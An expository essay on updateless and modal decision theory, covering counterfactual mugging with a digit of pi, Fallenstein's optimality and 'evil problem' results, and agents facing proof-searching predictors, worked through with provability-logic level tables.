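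The program with the digit of pi has another problem when the digit is odd. For example, the 10,001st digit is 5. If the predictor uses that digit, PA proves that Pay leads to 10,000, so the agent returns Pay, although nobody will ask it for money. Such an agent refuses to pay when the digit is even but still collects the money when it is odd. This is not the intended puzzle, because the predictor was supposed to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even, and calling A() only reveals what it does given that the digit is odd.

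A reader of Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argued that the intended question has no answer, since an agent that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd. The objection drew agreement and the remark that stating the problem now looked about as hard as solving it. Another commenter suggested that the predictor could compare proof lengths and treat the agent as one that pays if "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent doesn't pay". A third asked why an agent should lose money just because the digit happens to have a short proof.

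### Is refusing a mistake?

Slepnev's 2012 post gives an argument that it is, based on what an agent would want its successor to do.

1. An agent that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the predictor, and the first agent will receive the payoff.
2. All that matters about the successor is whether it pays when asked.
3. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins 10,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even.
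4. An agent that gives both possibilities an equal chance accepts this bet. It writes a successor that will pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

If an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to do, an agent that refuses is making a mistake. Slepnev found this conclusion startling because it requires an agent to keep making sacrifices for the sake of worlds it has proved impossible.

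Dai's bargaining problem raises the same issue without a predictor. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it therefore controls a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maximizer asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. Dai asked how far this reasoning should go, and whether it also covers deals one would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. His practical example was two people who are building an AI together and must decide whether to fix the weights of their goals now or let the AI set them later, when it knows more.

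One commenter argued for keeping control because agents that coordinate should use all the knowledge they share. Both agents can calculate the digit, so the commenter thought the world in which it is even should be given no weight. Dai answered that if the same agent could change itself before calculating the digit, it would choose to become one that hands over control. The commenter then said they no longer knew the correct decision.

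Another argument for paying was that about half of all such digits are even, so a theory that always pays does better across many problems of this kind. The objection was that this replaces the original problem with one in which the agent faces all the digits together.

The source of the digit also matters. The result of a fair toss doesn't depend on what the predictor wants, but a predictor that chooses its own digit could pick one it knows to be even and so easily exploit an agent that always pays.

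By 2013, Slepnev wanted a decision theory that pays in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi but still calculates the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet on it. A proof-based agent calculates the digit for the bet but doesn't pay in the mugging. To pay, it would have to leave some facts uncalculated and give weight to both possible answers, using probabilities inherited from creators who didn't know which was true.

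## What has been proved about optimality

If PA can trace the universe program for every action, modal UDT gets the highest payoff that the program offers. Fallenstein studied what happens when PA can't do this, and showed that no modal decision theory does best in every fair problem. But for each fair problem, modal UDT does best if it searches for proofs in a strong enough formal theory.

### Which problems count as fair

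Slepnev had set aside universes that inspect the agent's source code, since they can penalize any agent. Such universes can also favour any agent. For example, a LessWrong commenter invented Alphabetic Decision Theory, which picks the option that comes first alphabetically. It wins if a predictor pays agents that use the theory and tortures everyone else.

Fallenstein's condition excludes such problems. Let a and b stand for the choices of two agents, and write a ↔ b for the claim that they take the same action. A decision problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

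(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

Extensionality requires a decision problem to give the same outcome to any two agents that act alike, even if PA cannot prove that they do. Every modal decision problem already does this for agents that provably act alike. This follows from a substitution rule for GL in *A primer on provability logic*: if GL proves that two formulas are equivalent, one can replace the other anywhere, even inside a box.

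For example, suppose a problem gives the good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1, and another takes it exactly when PA is consistent. Both take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first, so only the first gets the good outcome. This problem isn't extensional, and none of the guarantees below apply to problems like it.

Extensionality follows by ordinary logic when a problem's formulas mention the agent's actions only outside boxes, as they do when U() merely calls A(). The formulas may still contain boxes around statements that don't mention those actions.

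A provably extensional problem amounts to a table that assigns one outcome to each action. Let b be an agent that takes action i in every universe. The condition then becomes "any agent that takes action i gets what b gets", which determines the outcome for i without referring to the agent that is playing. Each assignment in the table is therefore a formula without variables, which is either true or false, though PA may be unable to prove which.

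The condition captures this notion of fairness, and LaVictoire described such problems as "truly one-player" games. But the condition does not limit where the table comes from. The table may depend on what another program does, even if that program uses the same decision theory as the player.

### Problems aimed at one theory

The LessWrong contributor drnickbone used this freedom to design a problem against timeless decision theory (TDT), Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, which takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Before the player enters, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. The large box holds 1,000,000 if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing otherwise. The small box holds 1,000 as usual.

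A TDT player can prove that its choice matches the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. A player who follows any other theory can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. Yet the predictor doesn't look at who is playing, and anyone who takes both boxes gets the same amount.

Several readers thought this was disguised discrimination. One imagined TDT-prime, which differs from TDT in some irrelevant detail, so the predictor doesn't recognize it as a duplicate. TDT-prime would take both boxes and win. Another reader replied that, whatever the predictor thinks, the variant wins only if it can tell that its own choice isn't tied to the simulated one. An agent could try to gain this independence by adding a random bit to its source code. But variants that can prove their choices independent would no longer cooperate with one another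 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and someone could still build a new problem around each variant.

Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a proof about modal decision theories. For a theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, the "evil" problem works as follows.

1. Define a comparison F(a, b) of two choices. It gives the best outcome if a and b differ, and the second-best if they are the same.
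2. Put T into the universe F(a, a), in which both choices are its own. By the fixed point theorem, T makes a definite choice there. Call it B.
3. Define the evil problem as P(a) = F(a, B). The player gets the best outcome for acting differently from B and the second-best for acting alike. The variable a appears only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional.
4. T's choice in P is the solution X of the equation X ↔ T(P(X)). B solves this equation, because P(B) is F(B, B) and step 2 defined B as T's response to that universe. Solutions are unique, so T chooses B and gets the second-best outcome.
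5. Another theory ignores its universe, takes action 2 if B is action 1, and takes action 1 otherwise. It gets the best outcome.

So no modal decision theory is optimal on every provably extensional problem. This includes modal UDT, whatever axioms the programmer has given it.

The two choices in F(B, B) are the same by definition, so GL proves that this universe always gives the second-best outcome. By the substitution rule, B is therefore what T does in a universe where its choice makes no difference. To build an evil problem, one puts T in such a universe, notes which action it takes, and rewards any agent that takes a different one.

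Paul Christiano pointed out that an agent can escape this by choosing at random, if the universe can't observe the random source. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone had already covered this case with a second problem. The predictor simulates a TDT agent many times and puts 1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes that agent is least likely to take, breaking ties in favour of the lowest number. The player may take one box. A TDT player has the same probabilities as the simulated agent, so its chance of taking the prize is at most 1/10, which it reaches by picking uniformly. Anyone else can work out that the prize is then in box 1. With N boxes, the TDT player's best chance falls to 1/N.

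### An axiom for each problem

Fallenstein's positive result concerns modal UDT with an extra axiom. For a true formula φ without variables, UDT(φ) is modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an added axiom). As with PA+1, the agent can still be defined in provability logic, by replacing □X with □(φ → X).

The theorem is that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ with which UDT(φ) gets the best outcome that any agent can get. This φ lists the actual outcome of each action, in statements such as "an agent that always takes action 3 gets outcome 2".

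1. Any agent takes some action, and by extensionality it gets the outcome listed for that action. The best possible result is therefore the best outcome in the table. Call this outcome j, and let i be the first action in the agent's search order that leads to it.
2. PA+φ proves "if UDT(φ) takes action i, the outcome is j". If the agent takes i, it acts like the agent that always takes i. By extensionality both get the same outcome, and by φ this outcome is j.
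3. The agent tests outcomes from best to worst, so its search stops at this conditional if it hasn't stopped already.
4. Suppose the search stopped earlier, at an action i′ and an outcome j′ at least as good as j. The agent then takes i′. PA+φ is sound, because PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent really gets j′. By step 1 no agent can do better than j, so j′ equals j. But then i′ leads to j and comes before i in the search order, which contradicts the choice of i. So the search stops at i.

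The last step fails if φ is false. In the 5-and-10 problem, PA can prove the true table. If the programmer adds the axiom that the 5-dollar action pays 10, the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves every statement. The agent then takes whichever action it tests first, which may be the 5-dollar action.

The theorem is easy to overrate, because its axiom gives the true table, and anyone who knows the table can read off the best action. The theorem does show that modal UDT can use this knowledge. An agent that finds a spurious proof may ignore a correct table. Agents without a chicken rule did this in the 5-and-10 problem, even though PA could prove how much each action paid. Modal UDT never ignores a correct table, so it can miss the best outcome in a fair problem only if its theory cannot prove enough of the table.

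The theorem also doesn't contradict the result about evil problems, which is that every theory has a fair problem that defeats it. For each fair problem, some version of modal UDT does best, but it is never the version that the problem targets.

Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had previously proved a more complicated version for agents with a limit on proof length.

### Doing at least as well as a rival

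Christiano suggested a stronger statement, which Fallenstein then proved. For any modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem, if φ is true and PA+φ proves which action T takes and which outcome it gets, then UDT(φ) does at least as well as T.

The proof resembles the one above. Suppose T takes action i and gets outcome j. PA+φ proves this, and by extensionality it also proves that if UDT(φ) takes i, it gets j. The search therefore stops at this conditional or at an earlier one, whose outcome is at least as good as j. The conditional it stops at is true because PA+φ is sound, so UDT(φ) gets that outcome.

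This version requires the agent to know only what one rival does and gets, rather than the whole table. The agent may also find something better on its own. The first theorem follows from this version by letting T be the constant agent that always takes the best action. UDT then needs to know only that T gets the best outcome, which is a single row of the table.

It also provides a standard for comparing decision theories that still works despite the evil problems. No theory does best on every problem, but Christiano thought a good theory should do as well as any competitor once it knows what the competitor does. He suspected that UDT was essentially the only theory that meets this standard.

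### Consistency axioms are enough

So far, each problem has needed its own axiom. Fallenstein and Herreshoff found that a single series of axioms covers all of them, namely the consistency axioms that turn PA into PA+1, PA+2 and so on. In provability logic, the axiom of PA+n is ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row.

The entries in a fair problem's table are formulas without variables, so they all have their true values at every level from some n on. PA+n therefore proves the table, and the proof of the optimality theorem works with PA+n in place of PA+φ. Every larger n also works, because the stronger theory still proves the table and is sound if PA is.

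The optimality result relies on a fact about formulas without variables, which is in George Boolos's textbook *The Logic of Provability*. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

If the formulas that determine the table contain N boxes in total, every entry has its final value by level N, and PA+N is enough. A programmer can therefore choose a sufficient theory by counting boxes, without knowing what the table contains.

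Still, no single n is enough for every problem, because modal UDT searching in PA+n has an evil problem of its own.

### The evil problem level by level

In the evil problem aimed at ordinary modal UDT, the target searches for proofs in PA and tests action 1 before action 2. The target always takes the same action as itself, so it provably gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. For this agent, "action 1 leads to the best outcome" is therefore equivalent to "I do not take action 1".

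At level 0, every boxed statement is true, so the target takes action 1. This makes "I do not take action 1" false at level 0, but "I do not take action 2" is true there, so the target takes action 2 at level 1. By level 2, both statements have failed at a lower level, so the search moves on to the second-best outcome. PA proves that action 1 leads to this outcome, so the target takes action 1 at level 2 and every later level.

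The problem rewards a player for differing from the target, so the target's actions determine the table. Suppose the player is modal UDT searching in PA+1, also testing action 1 first. Level 0 does not affect its search.

| Level | Target's action | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to | PA+1 agent's action | PA+1 agent's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | second-best | best | 1 | second-best |
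| 1 | 2 | best | second-best | 1 | best |
| 2 | 1 | second-best | best | 1 | second-best |
| 3 and above | 1 | second-best | best | 2 | best |

At levels 0 and 1, the PA+1 agent has no lower level to check, so it can prove the first statement it tries, that action 1 leads to the best outcome, and it takes action 1. At level 2, it has only level 1 to check, where action 1 led to the best outcome, so it takes action 1 again. This time it gets the second-best outcome, so at level 3 it can no longer prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome. It can prove this of action 2, because it didn't take action 2 at levels 1 and 2, so it takes action 2. This does lead to the best outcome, so the agent takes action 2 at every later level.

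The last row gives the real outcome, so the target gets the second-best outcome and the PA+1 agent gets the best. But the PA+1 agent's result depends partly on its search order. The table still changes between levels 1 and 2, so PA+1 does not prove what the two actions lead to. If the PA+1 agent tests action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1, action 1 at level 2, action 2 at level 3, and action 1 from level 4 on, so it gets the second-best outcome. PA+2 proves the true table, so an agent that searches in PA+2 gets the best outcome whichever action it tests first.

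The target has not made a mistake given what PA proves, since PA refutes neither of its actions and proves that each leads to the second-best outcome. Fallenstein distinguished two standards. The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents that might have been put in its place, and the target does badly on that comparison. The other standard compares the agent's outcome with what the same agent would have got by acting differently. Intuitively, the predictor would have foreseen the different action too, and the target would still have got the second-best outcome.

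### A bet on the consistency of PA

Fallenstein used another fair problem to show that PA-based UDT can fail even when the problem isn't designed to defeat it. Action 1 gives the good outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 gives it if PA is inconsistent. Otherwise the outcome is bad. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove its own consistency. According to Fallenstein, the agent therefore can't prove any conditional of the form "if I take this action, I get that outcome". It would then take its default action, which might be the wrong one.

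The agent may indeed choose badly, but this explanation is wrong. Suppose the agent tests action 1 first. One can argue within PA as follows. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the first conditional the agent tests, and the agent would take action 1. So if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent, in which case action 2 gives the bad outcome. PA therefore does prove that if the agent takes action 2, it gets the bad outcome.

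| Level | First conditional that the agent can prove | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 leads to the good outcome | 1 | bad |
| 1 | action 2 leads to the good outcome | 2 | bad |
| 2 | action 1 leads to the bad outcome | 1 | good |
| 3 and above | action 2 leads to the bad outcome | 2 | bad |

The agent takes action 2 because PA proves that action 2 leads to the bad outcome and proves nothing about action 1. The agent never reaches its default, so changing the default wouldn't help.

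If the agent tests action 2 first, the same argument leads it to the good outcome. PA proves that the agent would take action 2 if PA were inconsistent. So PA also proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent and the outcome is good. The agent finds this proof and takes action 1. The result therefore depends on the order in which the programmer lists the actions. With PA+1, the agent takes action 1 in either order.

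Fallenstein's description does fit a similar bet, in which action 1 wins if PA+1 is consistent and action 2 wins otherwise. If the PA-based agent tests action 1 first, it takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at levels 1 and 2, and action 1 at level 3. From level 4 on, it can prove none of the four conditionals and takes its default. If its default is action 1, it gets the good outcome.

This variation also shows that a stronger theory can do worse. A PA+1 agent that tests action 1 first is in the same position as the PA-based agent in the original bet. It proves that action 2 leads to the bad outcome and takes action 2. So the PA-based agent with the right default wins, the PA+1 agent loses, and a PA+2 agent wins. The optimality theorem guarantees the best outcome once n is large enough to settle the table, but it guarantees nothing for smaller n.

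### Does the evil problem only beat agents that think less?

Christiano objected that evil problems rest on a computational trick. To choose well, the winner has to work out what the target does, so it has to think for strictly longer than the target. On this view, it's no surprise that the winner can answer a question slightly too hard for the target. The target could do just as well if someone told it what the winner decides, so the winner's advantage is extra information rather than better judgment.

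The result about rivals supports much of this. In the evil problem above, the programmer could give modal UDT the axiom that an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome. The axiom is true, so the agent that searches with it gets that outcome. The problem's target is still the original agent, which lacks the axiom.

Christiano's description is less accurate about thinking longer. The program "return 2" wins this problem without any reasoning, but only because the target happens to take action 1. It would lose to a target that took action 2, so the description fits only an agent that knows why its action is right. Thinking longer also doesn't always help, since the PA+1 agent that tests action 2 first still gets the second-best outcome.

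Christiano himself raised a harder case, in a follow-up that began with "Nevermind", where the problem is built around an agent that has already received the advice. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the large box is full equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after hearing that a causal decision theorist takes both. The UDT player has heard the same advice, so its choice is still linked to the simulated one. It gets 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so it takes one. The causal decision theorist takes both and gets 1,001,000, so the UDT player does worse even though it knew the other agent's action.

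The theorem still holds because it also requires the agent to know the rival's outcome, and here nobody can truthfully give the agent that information. If the UDT agent had a proof that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, it would take both. The simulated agent would have the same proof and also take both, so the large box would be empty and the causal decision theorist would get only 1,000.

The same holds for modal UDT with any true axiom φ. The evil problem aimed at UDT(φ) is fair, and UDT(φ) provably gets the second-best outcome in it. If PA+φ proved that some rival takes a particular action there and gets the best outcome, UDT(φ) would get the best outcome too, which is a contradiction. So PA+φ cannot prove this of any rival, even one that does get the best outcome.

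Christiano's standard therefore depends on the order of choices. Modal UDT can match any rival if the axiom is chosen after the problem is fixed, but not if the problem is designed after the axiom is fixed. One reader of drnickbone's post compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in which each consistent extension of PA by finitely many axioms leaves some statement undecided. Another thought that the line between fair and unfair problems mattered less than which problems agents will face. A predictor that happens to simulate the player's algorithm, and rewards everyone else for differing from it, would be unusual unless many agents run the same published program.

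## When the environment predicts the agent by proof

The optimality theorem covers fair problems, in which the outcome provably depends only on the action taken. It no longer applies if the environment predicts the agent by searching for proofs, as the agent does to choose its action. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem searches for a PA proof that the agent takes one box, instead of running the agent, and fills the large box only if there is one.

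```
def U():
    if PA proves "A() = 1":
        large_box = 1000000
    else:
        large_box = 0
    if A() == 1:
        return large_box
    else:
        return large_box + 1000
```

The program "return 1" takes one box and gets 1,000,000, because PA can prove what it returns. The program "return 2" takes both boxes and gets 1,000. If PA is sound, no agent can get 1,001,000, because PA would have to prove that the agent takes one box when it takes both. So "return 1" gets the highest possible payoff, while modal UDT does not.

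### Modal UDT misses the million

Fallenstein and Soares's program showed that modal UDT takes its default action here, and a table of levels shows why. At level k, the large box is full if the agent took one box at every lower level. There are two actions and four possible payoffs, so the agent tests up to eight conditionals. Suppose it tests taking one box before taking both.

| Level | Large box | First conditional that the agent can prove | Action | Payoff |
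|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | one box yields 1,001,000 | one box | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | full | both boxes yield 1,001,000 | both | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | empty | both boxes yield 1,001,000 | both | 1,000 |
| 3 | empty | one box yields 1,000,000 | one box | 0 |
| 4 and above | empty | none | default | 0 or 1,000 |

At level 0 every proof exists, so the agent acts on the first conditional it tests and takes one box. At level 1 it can prove that taking both yields 1,001,000, but only because it didn't take both at level 0. It takes both, and the box is still full because the agent took one box at level 0. At level 2 the agent takes both again because of the same conditional, but the box is now empty.

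That conditional is therefore false at level 2, and at level 3 the agent moves on to the payoff of 1,000,000. It can prove that taking one box yields this amount, because that happened at level 0 and the agent took both boxes at levels 1 and 2. It takes one box and finds it empty. By level 4, taking one box has yielded 1,000,000 at one level and 0 at another, and taking both boxes has yielded 1,001,000 at one level and 1,000 at another. PA can't prove any single payoff for either action, so the agent takes its default action.

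A programmer might set the default to one box, since that is the right answer to Newcomb's problem. The agent then takes one box but gets nothing, because PA can't prove that it will, since it took both at levels 1 and 2. With two boxes as the default, the agent gets 1,000.

The result changes if the agent tests taking both boxes first.

| Level | Large box | First conditional that the agent can prove | Action | Payoff |
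|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | both boxes yield 1,001,000 | both | 1,001,000 |
| 1 | empty | both boxes yield 1,001,000 | both | 1,000 |
| 2 | empty | one box yields 1,001,000 | one box | 0 |
| 3 and above | empty | one box yields 0 | one box | 0 |

The agent now takes one box and gets 0 whatever its default is. PA can prove that one box yields 0:

1. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take both boxes, because the first conditional it tests would be provable. So if the agent takes one box, PA is consistent.
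2. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, then by step 1 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it would then be inconsistent.
3. So if the agent takes one box, the predictor has found no proof and the box is empty.

PA doesn't prove any particular payoff for taking both boxes, because taking both yields 1,001,000 at level 0 and 1,000 at level 1. The agent checks every payoff, down to the worst, before it reaches its default action. It therefore takes the only action whose payoff PA proves, even though that payoff is 0. A version that skipped the worst payoff would reach its default action.

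Searching for proofs in a stronger theory doesn't get the agent the million in either case. An agent that searches in PA+n and tests one box first goes through the same stages as in the first table, n levels later, and ends at its default. An agent that tests both boxes first can prove that the box is empty if n is at least 1, so it takes both and gets 1,000.

For fair problems, by contrast, some PA+n is always strong enough. The theorem about rivals in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also fails here. The rival "return 1" provably gets 1,000,000, but modal UDT would get it by taking one box only if PA could also prove that modal UDT takes one box.

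### Two problems that no modal theory wins together

Perhaps modal UDT is just badly suited to such predictors, and some other modal theory would do well against them. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that none does well against all of them. His example needs two actions, two outcomes and two problems:

- In the first problem, the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action 1, and the bad outcome otherwise.
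- In the second, the agent gets the good outcome if PA proves that it takes action 2, and the bad outcome otherwise.

Each problem is easy on its own, because an agent that always takes the required action wins. But no modal decision theory wins both. Such a theory mentions outcomes only inside boxes, and every box is true at level 0, so the theory takes the same action in both problems at that level. Suppose this is action 1. Then in the second problem the agent doesn't take action 2 at level 0, so PA doesn't prove that it takes action 2, and the agent gets the bad outcome. If the shared action is action 2, the agent loses the first problem for the same reason.

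Modal UDT that tests action 1 first wins the first problem. In the second, it takes action 1 at levels 0 and 1, and action 2 from level 2 on. So it does take the action that the predictor rewards, but it gets the bad outcome because PA can't prove that it does.

An evil problem is less of an obstacle than LaVictoire's two problems, because the theory it targets can win it with an extra axiom. LaVictoire's problems are fixed in advance, and extra axioms don't help with them, because at level 0 an agent can already prove everything, whatever its axioms are.

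A commenter under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asked whether the result still holds if the predictors search in PA+100. LaVictoire's proof relies on Gödel's theorem and doesn't carry over to that case. The commenter concluded that an agent can win both problems by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. More generally, the commenter thought that with N actions, and a predictor for each action that searches in PA+M, some theory wins all N problems exactly when M is at least N − 1.

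The levels don't support this for modal decision theories as Fallenstein defined them. A predictor that searches in PA+M ignores all levels below M, so it has nothing to check at levels 0 to M and gives the good outcome there in all N problems. A modal theory's action at level M depends only on outcomes at lower levels. Those are the same in every problem, so the theory takes the same action in each. But each predictor requires a different action at level M, so the theory wins at most one problem. To win more, an agent needs some other way to tell the problems apart, such as reading the text of U().

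An agent that did what updateless decision theory is meant to do would choose action 1 in the first problem and action 2 in the second, and the predictors would foresee both choices. LaVictoire was therefore unhappy with the name "modal UDT" for an agent that can't do this, though he conceded that the name had caught on.

### An action that looks bad only to the agent

In Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor, the prediction affects the agent's payoff. Fallenstein found a problem with two actions and three outcomes in which PA proves a misleading statement about the agent's best action.

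```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return middle
    if PA proves "A() != 1":
        return worst
    else:
        return best
```

If PA is sound and an agent takes action 1, PA cannot prove that it doesn't. The worst outcome therefore never occurs, and any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT, however, takes action 2. The table below is for a version that searches in PA and tests action 1 first.

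| Level | Does PA prove "A() ≠ 1"? | First conditional that the agent can prove | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | action 1 leads to the best outcome | 1 | worst |
| 1 | no | action 2 leads to the best outcome | 2 | middle |
| 2 and above | no | action 2 leads to the middle outcome | 2 | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent doesn't take action 1. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

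Fallenstein proved this with Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't".

1. Suppose that PA proves C. By the text of U(), PA then also proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
2. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome.
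3. No action leads to two outcomes, so the proofs in steps 1 and 2 together refute A() = 1. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, which is what C asserts.
4. PA can follow this argument, so it proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

If the agent took action 1, C would imply that PA had proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent takes action 2.

An agent that searches in PA takes action 2 whatever order it tests the actions in, and so does an agent with an explicit chicken rule.

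In reality, the outcome of this problem depends only on the action, but GL can't prove this, so the problem isn't provably extensional. For example, the program "return 1" always takes action 1, while another agent takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Both take action 1 at level 1, but "return 1" gets the best outcome there and the other agent gets the worst, because it took action 2 at level 0.

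### Does a stronger theory help?

Fallenstein wrote at one point that modal UDT takes action 2 even with a stronger theory than PA, and at another that the proof works only for PA. Both remarks describe something real, because the answer depends on which action the agent tests first. Suppose that the agent searches in PA+1 and the environment still searches in PA. If the agent tests action 1 first, the table is:

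| Level | Does PA prove "A() ≠ 1"? | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | worst |
| 1 | no | 1 | best |
| 2 and above | no | 1 | best |

The agent's search ignores the bad result at level 0, so at level 1 it has no lower level to check and again takes the first action it tests. Since it took action 1 at level 0, PA can't prove that it doesn't take action 1, and it gets the best outcome. From level 2 on, the agent can therefore prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome. Every stronger PA+n gives the same result.

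If the agent tests action 2 first, it takes action 2 at levels 0 and 1. At level 2 it can prove, falsely, that action 1 leads to the best outcome. It takes action 1, but PA can now prove that it doesn't, because it takes action 2 at every lower level, so it gets the worst outcome. From level 3 on, the agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. The same happens if the agent uses any PA+n. It takes action 1 only at a level where PA can prove that it doesn't.

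Searching in PA+1 does not always solve the problem, even for agents that test action 1 first. If the environment also searches in PA+n, an agent that searches in PA+n still takes action 2.

### Which worlds the agent consults

Fallenstein explained the failure in terms of the worlds that a proof search examines. A model of PA is a structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Non-standard models also contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves a statement exactly when it is true in every model. So when an agent proves "if I take action a, the outcome is u", the outcome is u in every model in which it takes a.

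In most cases, the agent takes the rejected action only in non-standard models. In some of these models, one of the extra numbers satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1. That number doesn't encode an actual proof, because an actual proof is a finite text whose code is an ordinary number. But □⊥ is still true in the model, and so is every other statement of the form □X. Level 0 of the table describes these models.

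The chicken rule keeps PA from refuting any action, so for each action there is at least one model of PA in which the agent takes it. But in a non-standard model, the agent may take the action because of the rule, that is, because the model contains a "proof" that it won't. When PA can work out the universe's payoffs, this is the only way the oracle agent takes an action with a lower payoff. Its evaluation of a worse action therefore depends only on models where it takes that action despite a "proof" that it won't.

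This usually does no harm, since most environments don't depend on what is provable about the agent. In a world where the agent takes the 5 dollars out of contrariness, it still gets 5 dollars. Fallenstein's environment does depend on what is provable about the agent, which is what sets those worlds apart. Its rule can also be read in terms of possibility. "PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take action 1" means that the agent takes action 1 in some model of PA, so the environment gives the best outcome to an agent that takes action 1 when that was possible.

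Fallenstein thought this worse than the evil problems because the agent would do better by acting differently, unlike the targets of those problems. There is also no sign of trouble in the proofs, since PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. In the bet on the consistency of PA, by contrast, an agent that tests action 1 first can prove nothing about action 1, so it's no surprise that it may choose badly. Fallenstein had already shown that modal UDT chooses optimally when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, if those outcomes are taken as correct. The agent does choose optimally by that measure, but it has the wrong outcome for action 1.

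The example is contrived, but any environment that predicts the agent by proof depends on what is provable about the agent. Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor is one such environment.

### Escalating the theory with each search

Ordinary modal UDT uses the same theory for all of its searches. That theory can't prove its own consistency, so the later searches can't rely on the earlier ones having failed. Escalating modal UDT uses a stronger theory for each search, starting with PA+1 for the first and PA+2 for the second. Each theory can prove that all the earlier theories are consistent, so it can rule out proofs that the earlier searches didn't find.

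This makes the agent less sensitive to arbitrary settings. In Newcomb's problem with a PA predictor, escalating modal UDT takes both boxes and gets 1,000, regardless of which action it tests first or what its default is. It avoids the worst payoff but does not get the million.

The problem may also lie with the predictor, which searches in PA while the agent uses stronger theories. LaVictoire conjectured that a strong enough predictor would solve the problem. Suppose an environment's payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+m proves about that action, where m is larger than the number of searches the agent makes. He expected that the predictor would always be correct, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct predictor. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes the two halves of the conjecture with two small programs. In both, action 2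 always pays 5.

In the first program, action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise.

1. The agent first tests in PA+1 whether action 1 leads to 10. If PA+1 proved this, the agent would take action 1, and PA+100 would have proved that it takes action 2. PA+100 is sound, so there is no such proof.
2. The agent can't prove that action 2 leads to 10, or that action 1 leads to 5.
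3. It then proves that action 2 leads to 5, and takes action 2.

PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2. At levels 0 to 100, the predictor has nothing to check and so counts as having its proof, so action 1 yields 10 and the agent takes it. PA+100 predicts action 2 only if the agent takes it at every level from 100 on, and at level 100 the agent takes action 1. The agent takes action 2 from level 102 on, so PA+102 does predict it. PA+100 has many axioms that the agent's searches lack, but it can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent would find out and act on that.

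The second program swaps the payoffs for action 1, which now gives 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. The agent again starts by testing whether action 1 leads to 10. If PA+1 proved this, it could also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent takes action 2. That would prove PA+100 consistent, which PA+1 can't do. The agent's next two tests fail as well, and it takes action 2 for 5. This time PA+100 predicts it correctly. But the program "return 1" gets 10, so escalating modal UDT does worse than an agent that does no reasoning.

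The post suggests a predictor that would always be right about modal UDT. It would use PA together with every true Π₁ statement, which is a statement of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for any given number. The consistency of PA is a Π₁ statement, since it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. No program can list all the true Π₁ statements, so this predictor needs an oracle.

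### Agent Simulates Predictor

Another problem with prediction, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, arises when the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Gary Drescher described the problem, and Slepnev published a formal model in 2011. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a modest program that reasons well about the agent, and the agent is powerful enough to run the predictor before choosing. The agent therefore knows what is in the large box, and taking both boxes pays 1,000 more whatever the contents. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the large box empty, and the agent misses the million that a less powerful agent would have got.

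*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* turns this into a theorem about two proof searches, one in PA and one in ZFC. The PA search has no limit on proof length, so it can establish the result of any computation that finishes. The ZFC search only covers proofs up to length N, but ZFC can prove that PA is sound, which PA can't.

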